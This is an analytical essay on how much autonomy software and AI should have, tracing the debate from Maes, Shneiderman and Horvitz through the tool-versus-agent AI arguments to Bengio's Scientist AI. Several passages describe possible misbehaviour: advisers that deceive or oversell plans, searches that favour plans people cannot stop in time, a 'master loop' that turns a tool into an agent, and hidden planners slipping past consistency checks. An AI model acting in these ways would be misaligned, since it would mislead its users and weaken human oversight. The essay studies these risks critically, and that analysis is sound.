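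Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about how much software should do on its own initiative. Fischer usefully distinguishes adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour using a model of the user, from adaptable systems, which users change themselves. Maes wanted agents that learned people's interests and made suggestions they had not asked for. Shneiderman accepted this kind of learning only where it did not interfere with users' ability to predict what would happen.

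Maes pointed out that part of the disagreement came from their examples. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers were ordinary people who used the Web for a few hours a week. Neither presented an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task, and Shneiderman ended by asking researchers for studies of real users. Some of his predictions now look wrong. He considered natural-language software a failure and did not expect social interfaces to be the future of computing, but many people now use chatbots every day. Their popularity doesn't refute his argument about responsibility, though, and may make it more important.

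### When software should act without being asked

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he complained that agents often guessed badly what people wanted, acted at a bad moment and took too little account of the consequences of a mistake. He wanted software to weigh these things before acting.

His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then wait, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct. It had learned to estimate this probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

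If the software only chooses between acting and waiting, four outcomes are possible. Horvitz gave each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The values here are illustrative.

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 1 | 0 |
| Software doesn't act | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 when the user wants the action because they can still open the calendar themselves. If p is the probability that they want the action, the expected utility of acting is:

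p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The expected utility of not acting is:

p × u(not act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(not act, unwanted)

Acting is better when p is high, and waiting is better when p is low. At some probability, p*, the two are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

p* = [u(not act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] / ([u(not act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] + [u(act, wanted) − u(not act, wanted)])

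The first bracket is the harm from an unwanted action, and the last is the benefit from a wanted one. With the numbers in the table, the harm is 1 − 0 = 1 and the benefit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625. If LookOut is 70 per cent sure that the user wants a meeting, acting has an expected value of 0.7 and waiting 0.58, so it should act. At 50 per cent, acting has an expected value of 0.5 and waiting 0.7, so it should wait.

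The threshold depends as much on the design as on how well the software guesses. If the user can dismiss a mistaken appointment with one click, an unwanted action might be worth 0.7 instead of 0. The harm is then 0.3, and p* falls to 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. An action that nobody can undo, such as sending an angry email, would need much stronger evidence. Horvitz therefore wanted mistakes to do little harm. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and left the user to choose. If it asked a question and got no answer, it apologised and disappeared, behaviour Horvitz modelled on a courteous butler.

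Asking is often better than acting or waiting. Suppose a brief question is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the meeting, because it is a small nuisance but leads to the right result. With the values in the table, LookOut should wait if p is below about 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8. A program that cannot ask has to guess in the middle range.

The rule depends on accurate inputs. If LookOut estimates a 70 per cent chance that users want a meeting when they want one only 55 per cent of the time, it will act when it should wait. Someone also has to choose the utilities, and a company that earns money each time its software buys something may underestimate how much customers dislike unwanted purchases. Even with accurate inputs, Horvitz's rule treats each occasion separately. A program following it can take over a decision every day for a year without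 counting what the user forgets, unless the designer includes that loss.

Even when a program correctly guesses what someone wants, that person may want to make the choice themselves. A program might predict with 95 per cent confidence which name a couple will give their baby, but they would probably still prefer to fill in the birth certificate themselves. A designer can represent this preference by giving a low utility to acting even when the guess is right, but can't learn from the formula that this is needed.

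### High automation with high control

By 2020 Shneiderman thought the ten levels had misled designers. The levels put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, so more of one seems to mean less of the other. He proposed two scales, one for automation and one for human control. A bicycle has little automation and a lot of human control, and an airbag has the opposite. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for a lot of both, and gave the digital camera as an example.

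Shneiderman seems to be right about phone cameras. The camera sets the exposure, focuses and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. Photographers can see the result straight away and try again if they don't like it. They have probably lost nothing they cared about, and a beginner can take pictures that once required years of practice.

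But Shneiderman had once learned that a camera's automation can take away control too. At the second debate with Maes, who suggested that an autofocus camera was a kind of agent, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's camera. Shneiderman knew how to control the autofocus, which focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the picture. His colleague didn't, and pointed the camera at the stage, so it focused on a poster in the background and almost all the photographs were useless. Shneiderman thought he might share responsibility with his colleague and the manufacturer, since he had given no instructions and the camera gave too little feedback.

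The camera also shows how both views can be right. For any one setting, such as where to focus, either the camera or the photographer chooses, though the photographer may be able to override the camera, so the old scale is reasonable. Taking a photograph involves many choices, however, and a camera can automate the tedious ones, leaving the photographer more time for the rest. Shneiderman's two scales describe the whole job better, but a designer who wants people to keep control still has to specify which choices they will make.

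An autonomous coding agent is a harder case because it can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. Suppose a developer asks one to make an online shop load faster. The agent reads the code, changes forty files, runs the tests and submits the result for approval. The developer has chosen the goal and can limit which files the agent may edit, read every change and restore the old version.

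But a bad change to code may be harder to see than a blurred photograph. The agent might speed up the shop by storing prices for an hour, so that customers still see the old price for up to an hour after a sale begins. That is a business decision, and it may be one line among thousands. A developer who reads carefully will find it, but one who approves the change because the tests passed has no more control over that decision than if the agent had never asked for approval. Bainbridge's objection to checking also applies here, especially if the developer no longer writes enough code to judge it. And if the agent had permission to delete a customer database and did so, restoring the old version of the code will not bring the data back unless somebody kept a copy.

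A coding agent can therefore combine high automation with high human control, but the approval button provides only part of that control. Developers also need limits on what the agent can do, a way to reverse its changes, a clear account of its choices, and the time and knowledge to review them.

### Scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues divide the autonomy of AI agents into five levels, according to the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and either can hand tasks to the other. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead. An approver is involved only when the agent gets stuck or wants to do something risky, and an observer watches and can stop the agent in an emergency.

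The names make it easier to see what a design demands of people. Observers have the job that Bainbridge thought people do badly, which is to watch something that usually works and step in when it fails. An emergency stop helps only if they notice the emergency. Approvers are in a slightly better position because the agent draws their attention to particular decisions, but it also has to identify which decisions are risky. The coding agent that stored prices for an hour, for example, might not have asked for approval to do so.

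Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent should run. Testers could find this level by measuring how much help the agent needs from a user to reach a set standard of accuracy. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can work with less help, but it doesn't measure whether people want it to.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) also studies that question. Its Human Agency Scale rates the task rather than the agent, by how much human involvement the task calls for. At H1 the AI does the whole task alone, and at H2 it needs a person at a few key points. At H3 the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI needs substantial human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot work without continuous human involvement.

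In early 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers from 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks from a US government database of occupations. The workers talked about their work in short recorded interviews and rated tasks from their own jobs. The researchers asked them to think about job loss and how much they enjoyed a task before saying whether they wanted AI to do it. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what AI could do.

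Workers favoured automation for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Their most common reason, given in about 69 per cent of those cases, was to free time for more valuable work. When choosing a level of human involvement, though, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often preferred equal partnership. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary.

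These answers conflict less than they seem to. An accountant may be glad to stop copying figures between spreadsheets and still want to discuss the finished accounts with the software before a client sees them. But people may not act on what they say about a hypothetical AI once they have used a real one, and the experts were judging the AI of early 2025, which was much less capable than today's. If experts rated the same tasks again, they would probably say fewer need a person, so the gap between how much human involvement is necessary and how much workers want could be wider now. The survey also can't show whose preferences will count, since employers usually choose the software and how much of the work it does.

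## Tool AI and agent AI: the argument over whether the line can hold

Horvitz and Shneiderman could assume that if a program did too much, its designers would make it do less. In 2011 and 2012, people who worried about far more capable AI began to argue over whether its developers would have the same choice. Some thought developers could keep even very powerful AI as a tool that only gives advice. Others thought doing so was harder and less safe than it sounded, and that competition would push developers to build agents anyway.

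### Karnofsky's proposal

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong. The essay explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity that wanted to make the first artificial general intelligence safe. The institute expected this AI to be an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is, and it hoped to find a "Friendly" rule. Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but he reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

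Karnofsky proposed building something more like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the result for a person, including the likely consequences and the main alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

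Karnofsky also thought that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. It works out which action would make the quantity large, and it gains nothing if somebody takes that action. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but a person could notice the mistake and ask again.

This argument mixes three claims: that developers can build very powerful AI as a tool, that doing so is much safer, and that they probably will. Karnofsky made the third when he wrote that tool AI ought to be "our default picture" of how AGI will work, since practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did.

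Karnofsky had first tried the idea a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype and a supporter of the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a transcript of their call and the emails that followed. In one email, Karnofsky wrote the tool as a few lines of code. The program goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and stores the best action so far. The last line reports the best action.

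Tallinn replied that anyone could add a "master" loop that repeatedly queried the program for the next action and carried it out. He imagined a loop that queried it for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work. He thought the tool would be "enormously dangerous" in any case, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world.

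The ease of separating the two steps is also a weakness, because a developer who can turn an agent into a tool by changing one line of code can also change it back. Keeping the AI as a tool protects people from a developer who would have built an agent carelessly, but not from a developer or customer who wants one. Karnofsky doubted that many would want one. He told Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But Google had announced its self-driving car project seven months earlier.

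Tallinn also asked whether groups with rival systems would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky said yes, but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win. In the 2012 essay he added that someone racing for power would ignore theories of Friendliness too, so the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a reasonable argument against funding the Singularity Institute, but it means accepting that tools might lose to agents.

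### What a tool would have to explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that a tool sounds safe mainly because people describe it in ordinary English. Writing the program, he said, would require four abilities that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining that plan to the user.

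Even Google Maps can't check every route, so the one it finds depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on what the driver asked for. On harder problems, planning starts to resemble original research. Working out what a given sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to write a program that could solve any position in at most twenty moves. A system that planned better than people would have to do work like this and write its own programs. Karnofsky treats all of this as a single step, "calculate."

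Explaining a recommendation may be harder still. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could at least test the protein, but many of the plans people would want from a very powerful adviser, such as a reform of the banking system, cannot be tested safely.

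Designers could require plans that people understand, but then they need a way to score explanations. If they score an explanation by how well things turn out, the system may do best by telling people something false. If they score it by whether people end up with accurate beliefs, the system can still do harm. For example, its prediction that a bank will fail might frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which would cause the failure and make the prediction accurate.

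Stuart Armstrong came to a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for ending disease would be a long list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, so people choosing between such plans would depend on the system's summaries of them. They couldn't judge the summaries by comparing them, because they wouldn't know what each one summarised. Armstrong therefore thought writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem.

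He also noticed that a plan scores badly if people are likely to abandon it before it reaches the goal. A search for the plan that would work best will therefore favour plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late, even if the system has no wish to deceive anybody.

These objections are serious for plans that nobody can check, but they matter little for a route across town, which the driver can compare with a map. Karnofsky was imagining software whose reasoning people could inspect, while Armstrong and Yudkowsky were imagining software whose reasoning was too long or too strange to inspect. How serious the objections were depended largely on which kind developers would build.

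Yudkowsky had a simpler objection to the claim that tools were the default, which was that most software acts without human approval. Computers move data around in memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. When a robot can do a job, no factory instead gives its workers bracelets with blinking lights to guide their movements. People think of software as something that shows them information because that is the part they see. In Yudkowsky's view, developers involve a person when the person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, which it usually isn't.

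### The cost of waiting for people

The online writer Gwern Branwen turned this remark about cost into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues that agents will displace tools because agents are more useful, and because choosing actions also makes a system better at learning and reasoning.

The first argument, which comes with Wiener's remark about wanting a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, starts from the premise that customers want results more than advice. They would rather have the money than excellent advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds, and they would rather arrive than be given directions.

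The person in the middle also takes time. Suppose that people spend a share *h* of the total time on a job reviewing the machine's work, and that everything else becomes *s* times faster. The job as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/*h*. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on review | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Upper limit |
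|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |

Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a person accounts for half the delay in each decision. While that person stays involved, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, so it would fail in a market where rivals trade without waiting for a person.

The incentive to drop human review grows as the machine gets faster. If a job takes an hour of machine time and an hour of review, dropping the review halves the total time. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster and the review still takes an hour, the review accounts for 99 per cent of the total, and dropping it cuts the job from 60.6 minutes to 36 seconds.

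The formula assumes that every result has to wait for a person who works no faster than before. A firm can shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers, if the jobs don't depend on each other, or by checking only a sample or the riskiest cases. In some work, review takes up very little of the total time. If a drug company spends a week reviewing a compound suggested by a program and then six years testing it on patients, skipping the review would save about 0.3 per cent of the time. Gwern's argument is therefore much stronger for trading than for medicine.

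Speed also makes mistakes more expensive. In August 2012, three months after Karnofsky's essay, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. This didn't surprise Gwern, since no profitable firm in that business could afford to have many people checking its trades. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to remain.

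### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that a system can learn more from less data if it can choose what to look at, how long to think and what to try next, rather than only learning from whatever data it receives.

A simplified problem shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a system has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes, and an expert will tell it the answer at any point. If the points are random, the system needs roughly 1,000 answers to locate the change to within a thousandth. If it chooses the points, it can ask about the middle, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. Ten answers are enough, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

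Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can focus on the most relevant parts of an input or spend longer on hard questions. A program trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more if it could select more photographs of cats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, reached positions absent from those records, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

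"Action" has a very broad meaning in this argument. It includes a network focusing on one corner of a photograph, which isn't something a person might want to approve. AlphaGo took millions of actions in training, but its makers could still have sold it as a program that suggests moves to a human player. The argument gives developers a strong reason to let systems act during training, but less reason to let the finished product act unsupervised, unless it needs to search the web or run an experiment to find a good answer.

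Karnofsky had considered this exception. He thought a tool could collect data in a fixed set of safe ways and recommend anything further to a person. As people gained experience with these recommendations, they could stop reviewing the kinds that had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

Gwern also argues that Google Maps is less passive than it looks, because directions are meant to be followed. In what traffic engineers call Braess's paradox, good advice to each driver can make everyone slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. With half the drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the software finds a side street that links the two narrow roads and takes almost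 no time. The first driver to use it gets across in about 40 minutes, so the software recommends it to everyone. When all 4,000 drivers take it, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and nobody gains by going back, because either of the old routes now takes 85. The software has added 15 minutes to every journey only by displaying routes that drivers were free to ignore.

Karnofsky came to doubt that tools would be the default. In September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and he thought this method might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Neural networks also seemed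 to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

### Gwern's proof that agents perform at least as well

Gwern offers a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves as a tool. If *T* is the set of things a tool can do and *A* the set of things an agent can do, *A* contains everything in *T*. The best option in the larger set must be at least as good as the best option in the smaller one:

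max over *A* of performance ≥ max over *T* of performance

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and real systems may be neither. Gwern therefore adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

The proof also assumes that the extra options cost nothing. A company with a fixed budget might get a better adviser by spending all of it on advice. The proof further assumes that people treat the two systems alike. A hospital might let a program read its patient records if the program can only display answers, but refuse if it can also send emails. The tool would then have more information than the agent and might well perform better.

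Above all, the proof is about performance and not safety. If the numbers measure all the good and harm a system does, the same reasoning works in the other direction, because the larger set also contains the worst options:

min over *A* of overall value ≤ min over *T* of overall value

A tool that recommends deleting a customer database has made a bad suggestion, while an agent may already have deleted it. Gwern acknowledges at the start of the essay that agents can do harm. The proof helps explain why people would want agents, but it isn't a reason to trust them.

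### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether powerful AI had to be a single system. He proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task. He called this approach Comprehensive AI Services.

His main example of how a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals is translation. A superhuman translator would benefit from knowing a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its task is only to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers train it to translate well and to use as little computing as possible, plans about the rest of the world serve no purpose.

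Drexler then had to explain how services could cover everything that a general agent might do. He argued that advances in AI speed up human tasks, and will therefore speed up AI research, which consists of such tasks. One of the services can therefore be the development of new services. People who need something that no existing system provides can have a new system built, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that a general agent would add little value.

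Drexler drew the line in a different place from Karnofsky. His services could include agents that act without approval, such as the driving software in a car, provided their tasks were stable and limited. He wanted to avoid a single system with open-ended goals. His model is easier to defend against Gwern's first argument because a bounded service doesn't have to wait for a person. He also thought people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, without approving each step.

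Drexler also had a partial answer to Armstrong. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans. Plan A is worth 10 to the client if adopted but has a 40 per cent chance of being accepted. Plan B is worth 6 and has a 90 per cent chance. If designers score the adviser by expected results, A gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 and B gets 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the adviser recommends B and can raise its score further by overselling it. If they score each plan by what it would achieve once adopted, A gets 10 and B gets 6, and the adviser gains nothing by persuading the client. The client still has to understand the plan, however, and Drexler conceded that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing rather than accurate.

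He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that a group of services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Since services good enough to do everything could also build a general agent, he expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it.

### From assistants to agents

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The model only produces text, so it looks like the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind.

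The first products stayed close to that description. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an interface that took in text and returned text. In June 2021 GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, previewed Copilot as an AI pair programmer whose suggestions the programmer could accept or ignore. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, describing it as a model that interacts through conversation.

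In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT look up current information and use other companies' services. The same month a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal, asked it for the next step, carried out the step and reported the result back to it. This was more or less Tallinn's master loop, and OpenAI hadn't needed to write it. Auto-GPT was unreliable and often got stuck repeating steps, but it showed that little had to be added to a model that answers questions to make it act.

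That spring, West (2023) asked readers of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* who had been right in the old debate. JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong. Addison said that a single system could do far more than the tool camp would have predicted, yet was "extremely non-agentic", and had expected such general ability to require agency. Daniel Kokotajlo still thought development was heading towards agents. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people in the loop.

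They didn't take five years. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its model Claude look at a computer screen, move the cursor, click and type. The company warned that it was still experimental and made mistakes. (Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had joined the 2011 call between Karnofsky and Tallinn, where he suspected that the Singularity Institute's concepts wouldn't apply to what actually happened.)

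OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which it described as an agent that could use a web browser to do tasks for people. Operator chose its own clicks but asked for approval before steps such as placing an order, so for purchases it was at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Anthropic's Claude Code, released for testing in February, could edit files and run a programmer's tests. It normally asked for permission first, but users could turn off the requests with a setting whose name included the word "dangerously". In May OpenAI presented Codex as a software engineering agent that could work on many tasks at once, and in July it added an agent to ChatGPT.

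The training changed too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company trained the first model behind Codex by having it attempt real programming tasks and run the tests until they passed. Besides adding a loop to a system that predicted text, developers were now rewarding the system for completing tasks.

In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that one of the best models available could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around fifty minutes. By late 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

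### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky was right that very general ability could arrive in a system that only answers questions. He was also largely right that developers can separate working out an action from carrying it out. The same model can suggest a change to a program in a chat window or make the change itself, depending on the software around it and its permissions. But he expected the tool to remain the usual form, and developers turned it into an agent within about two years of ChatGPT's release. He had thought no reasonable person would want this, but the demand turned out to be ordinary. Programmers wanted the AI to fix the program, just as passengers now pay for driverless taxis to take them to their destinations.

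Yudkowsky was right about that demand. He was also right that explanation would be hard, as it is when someone has to approve several thousand lines of an agent's code. But he seems to have overestimated how hard it would be to get a machine to understand what people want. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of West's post pointed out that a robot running on a language model could probably fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room. AI safety researchers had used that task to show how literally a machine might take its orders. Language models learn from human writing what people usually mean by a request, but they may not stick to that meaning when a shortcut is available.

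Gwern's first argument has held up best. Companies moved to agents as soon as the models were good enough, and sold them as a way to get work done. The second argument looked weaker at first, because models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting text, without acting in the world. By the time of GPT-3, Gwern had noticed that a pure predictor could imitate agents surprisingly well. Reinforcement learning then made the models much better at long tasks, as the argument implied. Even so, people's involvement hasn't declined as fast as one might expect from the arithmetic. In mid-2026, for example, OpenAI's own researchers still often had to step in during their agents' longer tasks.

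Drexler's predictions have a mixed record, by his own account. In a 2023 review, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be worth building, and that such agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he was right that AI would speed up AI research before any system could improve itself without help, and companies do sell the models mostly for particular jobs.

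Kokotajlo had written that developers would build agents by default and that stopping them would take coordination. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants the most powerful systems to remain tools, and has proposed a "Scientist AI". Anyone with that aim has to offer developers something as useful as an agent or persuade them to accept something less useful.

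## Proposals to build powerful AI that does not act on its own

In 2012, Karnofsky expected powerful AI to remain a tool by default, but few people who want that outcome still expect it. Advocates of tool AI now propose new training methods, limits on which abilities developers may combine, and rules for what a model should do when it can't finish a task without breaking its limits. Some of these proposals would not produce a tool in the strict sense, because they allow agents as long as people can restrict and stop them.

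### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build an AI that explains the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this design Scientist AI. They define agency by three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions a system can take), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). They argue that most ways of losing control of an AI require all three, so developers could prevent them by removing one. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances, because it could only report probabilities, but its intelligence could keep growing.

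Their idea of a goal is stricter than the everyday one. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to give accurate probabilities that a mole is cancerous has no goal, but if its engineers make missed cancers count double in training, it acquires a preference. With the original program, any caution would come from the doctor, who could order a biopsy even when the probability is only 5 per cent.

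Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates theories of cause and effect and assigns each a probability based on how simple the theory is and how well it explains the data. An inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right by averaging over these theories.

Suppose fish are dying in a lake. The world model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the theory that pesticide is killing them, and 30 per cent to the theory that the warm water holds too little oxygen. If farmers stop spraying, the fish have a 90 per cent chance of recovering under the first theory and a 10 per cent chance under the second. The inference machine would calculate the chance of recovery as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A system that adopted the more likely theory would output 0.9, which is too confident. Scientist AI could also suggest the measurement that would best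 distinguish the theories, such as the oxygen level, and leave people to take it.

Much of the training data would be text written by people who are sometimes mistaken or lying. A language model learns to write as they do, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead record that somebody wrote a sentence, and treat the sentence's truth as one possible reason they wrote it. If a thousand websites claim that a diet cures arthritis, the claim may be true, or the websites' owners may all be selling the diet.

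### What LawZero has published

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a system. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

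Its main publication so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument that the predictor would be safe. The argument requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours one version of the predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers. Engineers fix the data in advance and score the predictor on how well it explains them. If a forecast turns out to be wrong, they can add the outcome to the data for a future version, but they can't choose between versions based on how their forecasts turned out. This rule excludes much of the reinforcement learning that has made recent models good at long tasks.

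The argument then groups all possible predictors by their score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* the most by which training could multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most:

*C* × *R*

If, for illustration, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are both small, but they infer this from the design, not from measurements.

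They expect *R* to be small because a predictor could rarely cause a catastrophe with one bad answer. It would have to call many dangerous actions safe, and those errors would have to combine into a plan. If a plan needed 20 such errors, and each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10⁴⁰. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

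The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not ordinary errors, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of one. The paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them.

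### Whether a predictor could be planning something

A system that predicts what planners will do has to do some planning itself. To forecast a grandmaster's next move, it must work out good chess moves, and to forecast a fraud, it must work out how someone might commit one. A good enough predictor could therefore contain mechanisms for pursuing goals, and these might start to influence its answers.

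Bengio and his colleagues reply that modelling an agent is different from being one. They also expect training to work against hidden goals, because each extra bit in a theory's description halves the initial probability that the world model assigns to it. A hidden agenda that takes 10 bits to describe therefore makes a theory 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less likely initially. They think an elaborate agenda would need many more bits and would also make predictions worse by using computing power.

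A factor of 1,024 would be poor protection against a catastrophe, though, and a system that already models human schemers in detail might need few extra bits to become a schemer itself. The calculation with 20 errors has a similar weakness, because a planner inside the predictor would coordinate the errors, so they would no longer be independent. The safety argument includes such predictors among the dangerous ones, but it depends on their being rare, and whether they are rare enough is an empirical question.

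As a further safeguard, the predictor can give its reasons as a chain of plain statements, each with a probability, and training penalises inconsistent chains. A hidden planner would have to reveal itself in the reasons or get a worse score for dishonesty. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the system can't put into words might escape this check. Even so, their case is better than Karnofsky's, because he assumed that a tool would have nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, while they offer a reason why training might produce such a system.

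### Acting through the people who listen

An AI that only answers questions still affects the world through people who act on its answers. Suppose an AI publishes a forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance is in fact 5 per cent. If it says 90 per cent, the forecast starts a run on the bank and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate once people had read it, so for a system designed only for accuracy, there is no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice could decide what happens to the bank.

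In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This works for the bank if people mainly want to know how sound it is, but it works badly for traffic, because a road that would be clear if nobody read the forecast may be jammed once everyone has. In the 2026 paper, the predictor works out the effects of publishing each forecast, and a separate program chooses among the self-fulfilling ones by written rules that people can inspect. The published forecast still influences what happens, and whoever writes the rules controls that influence.

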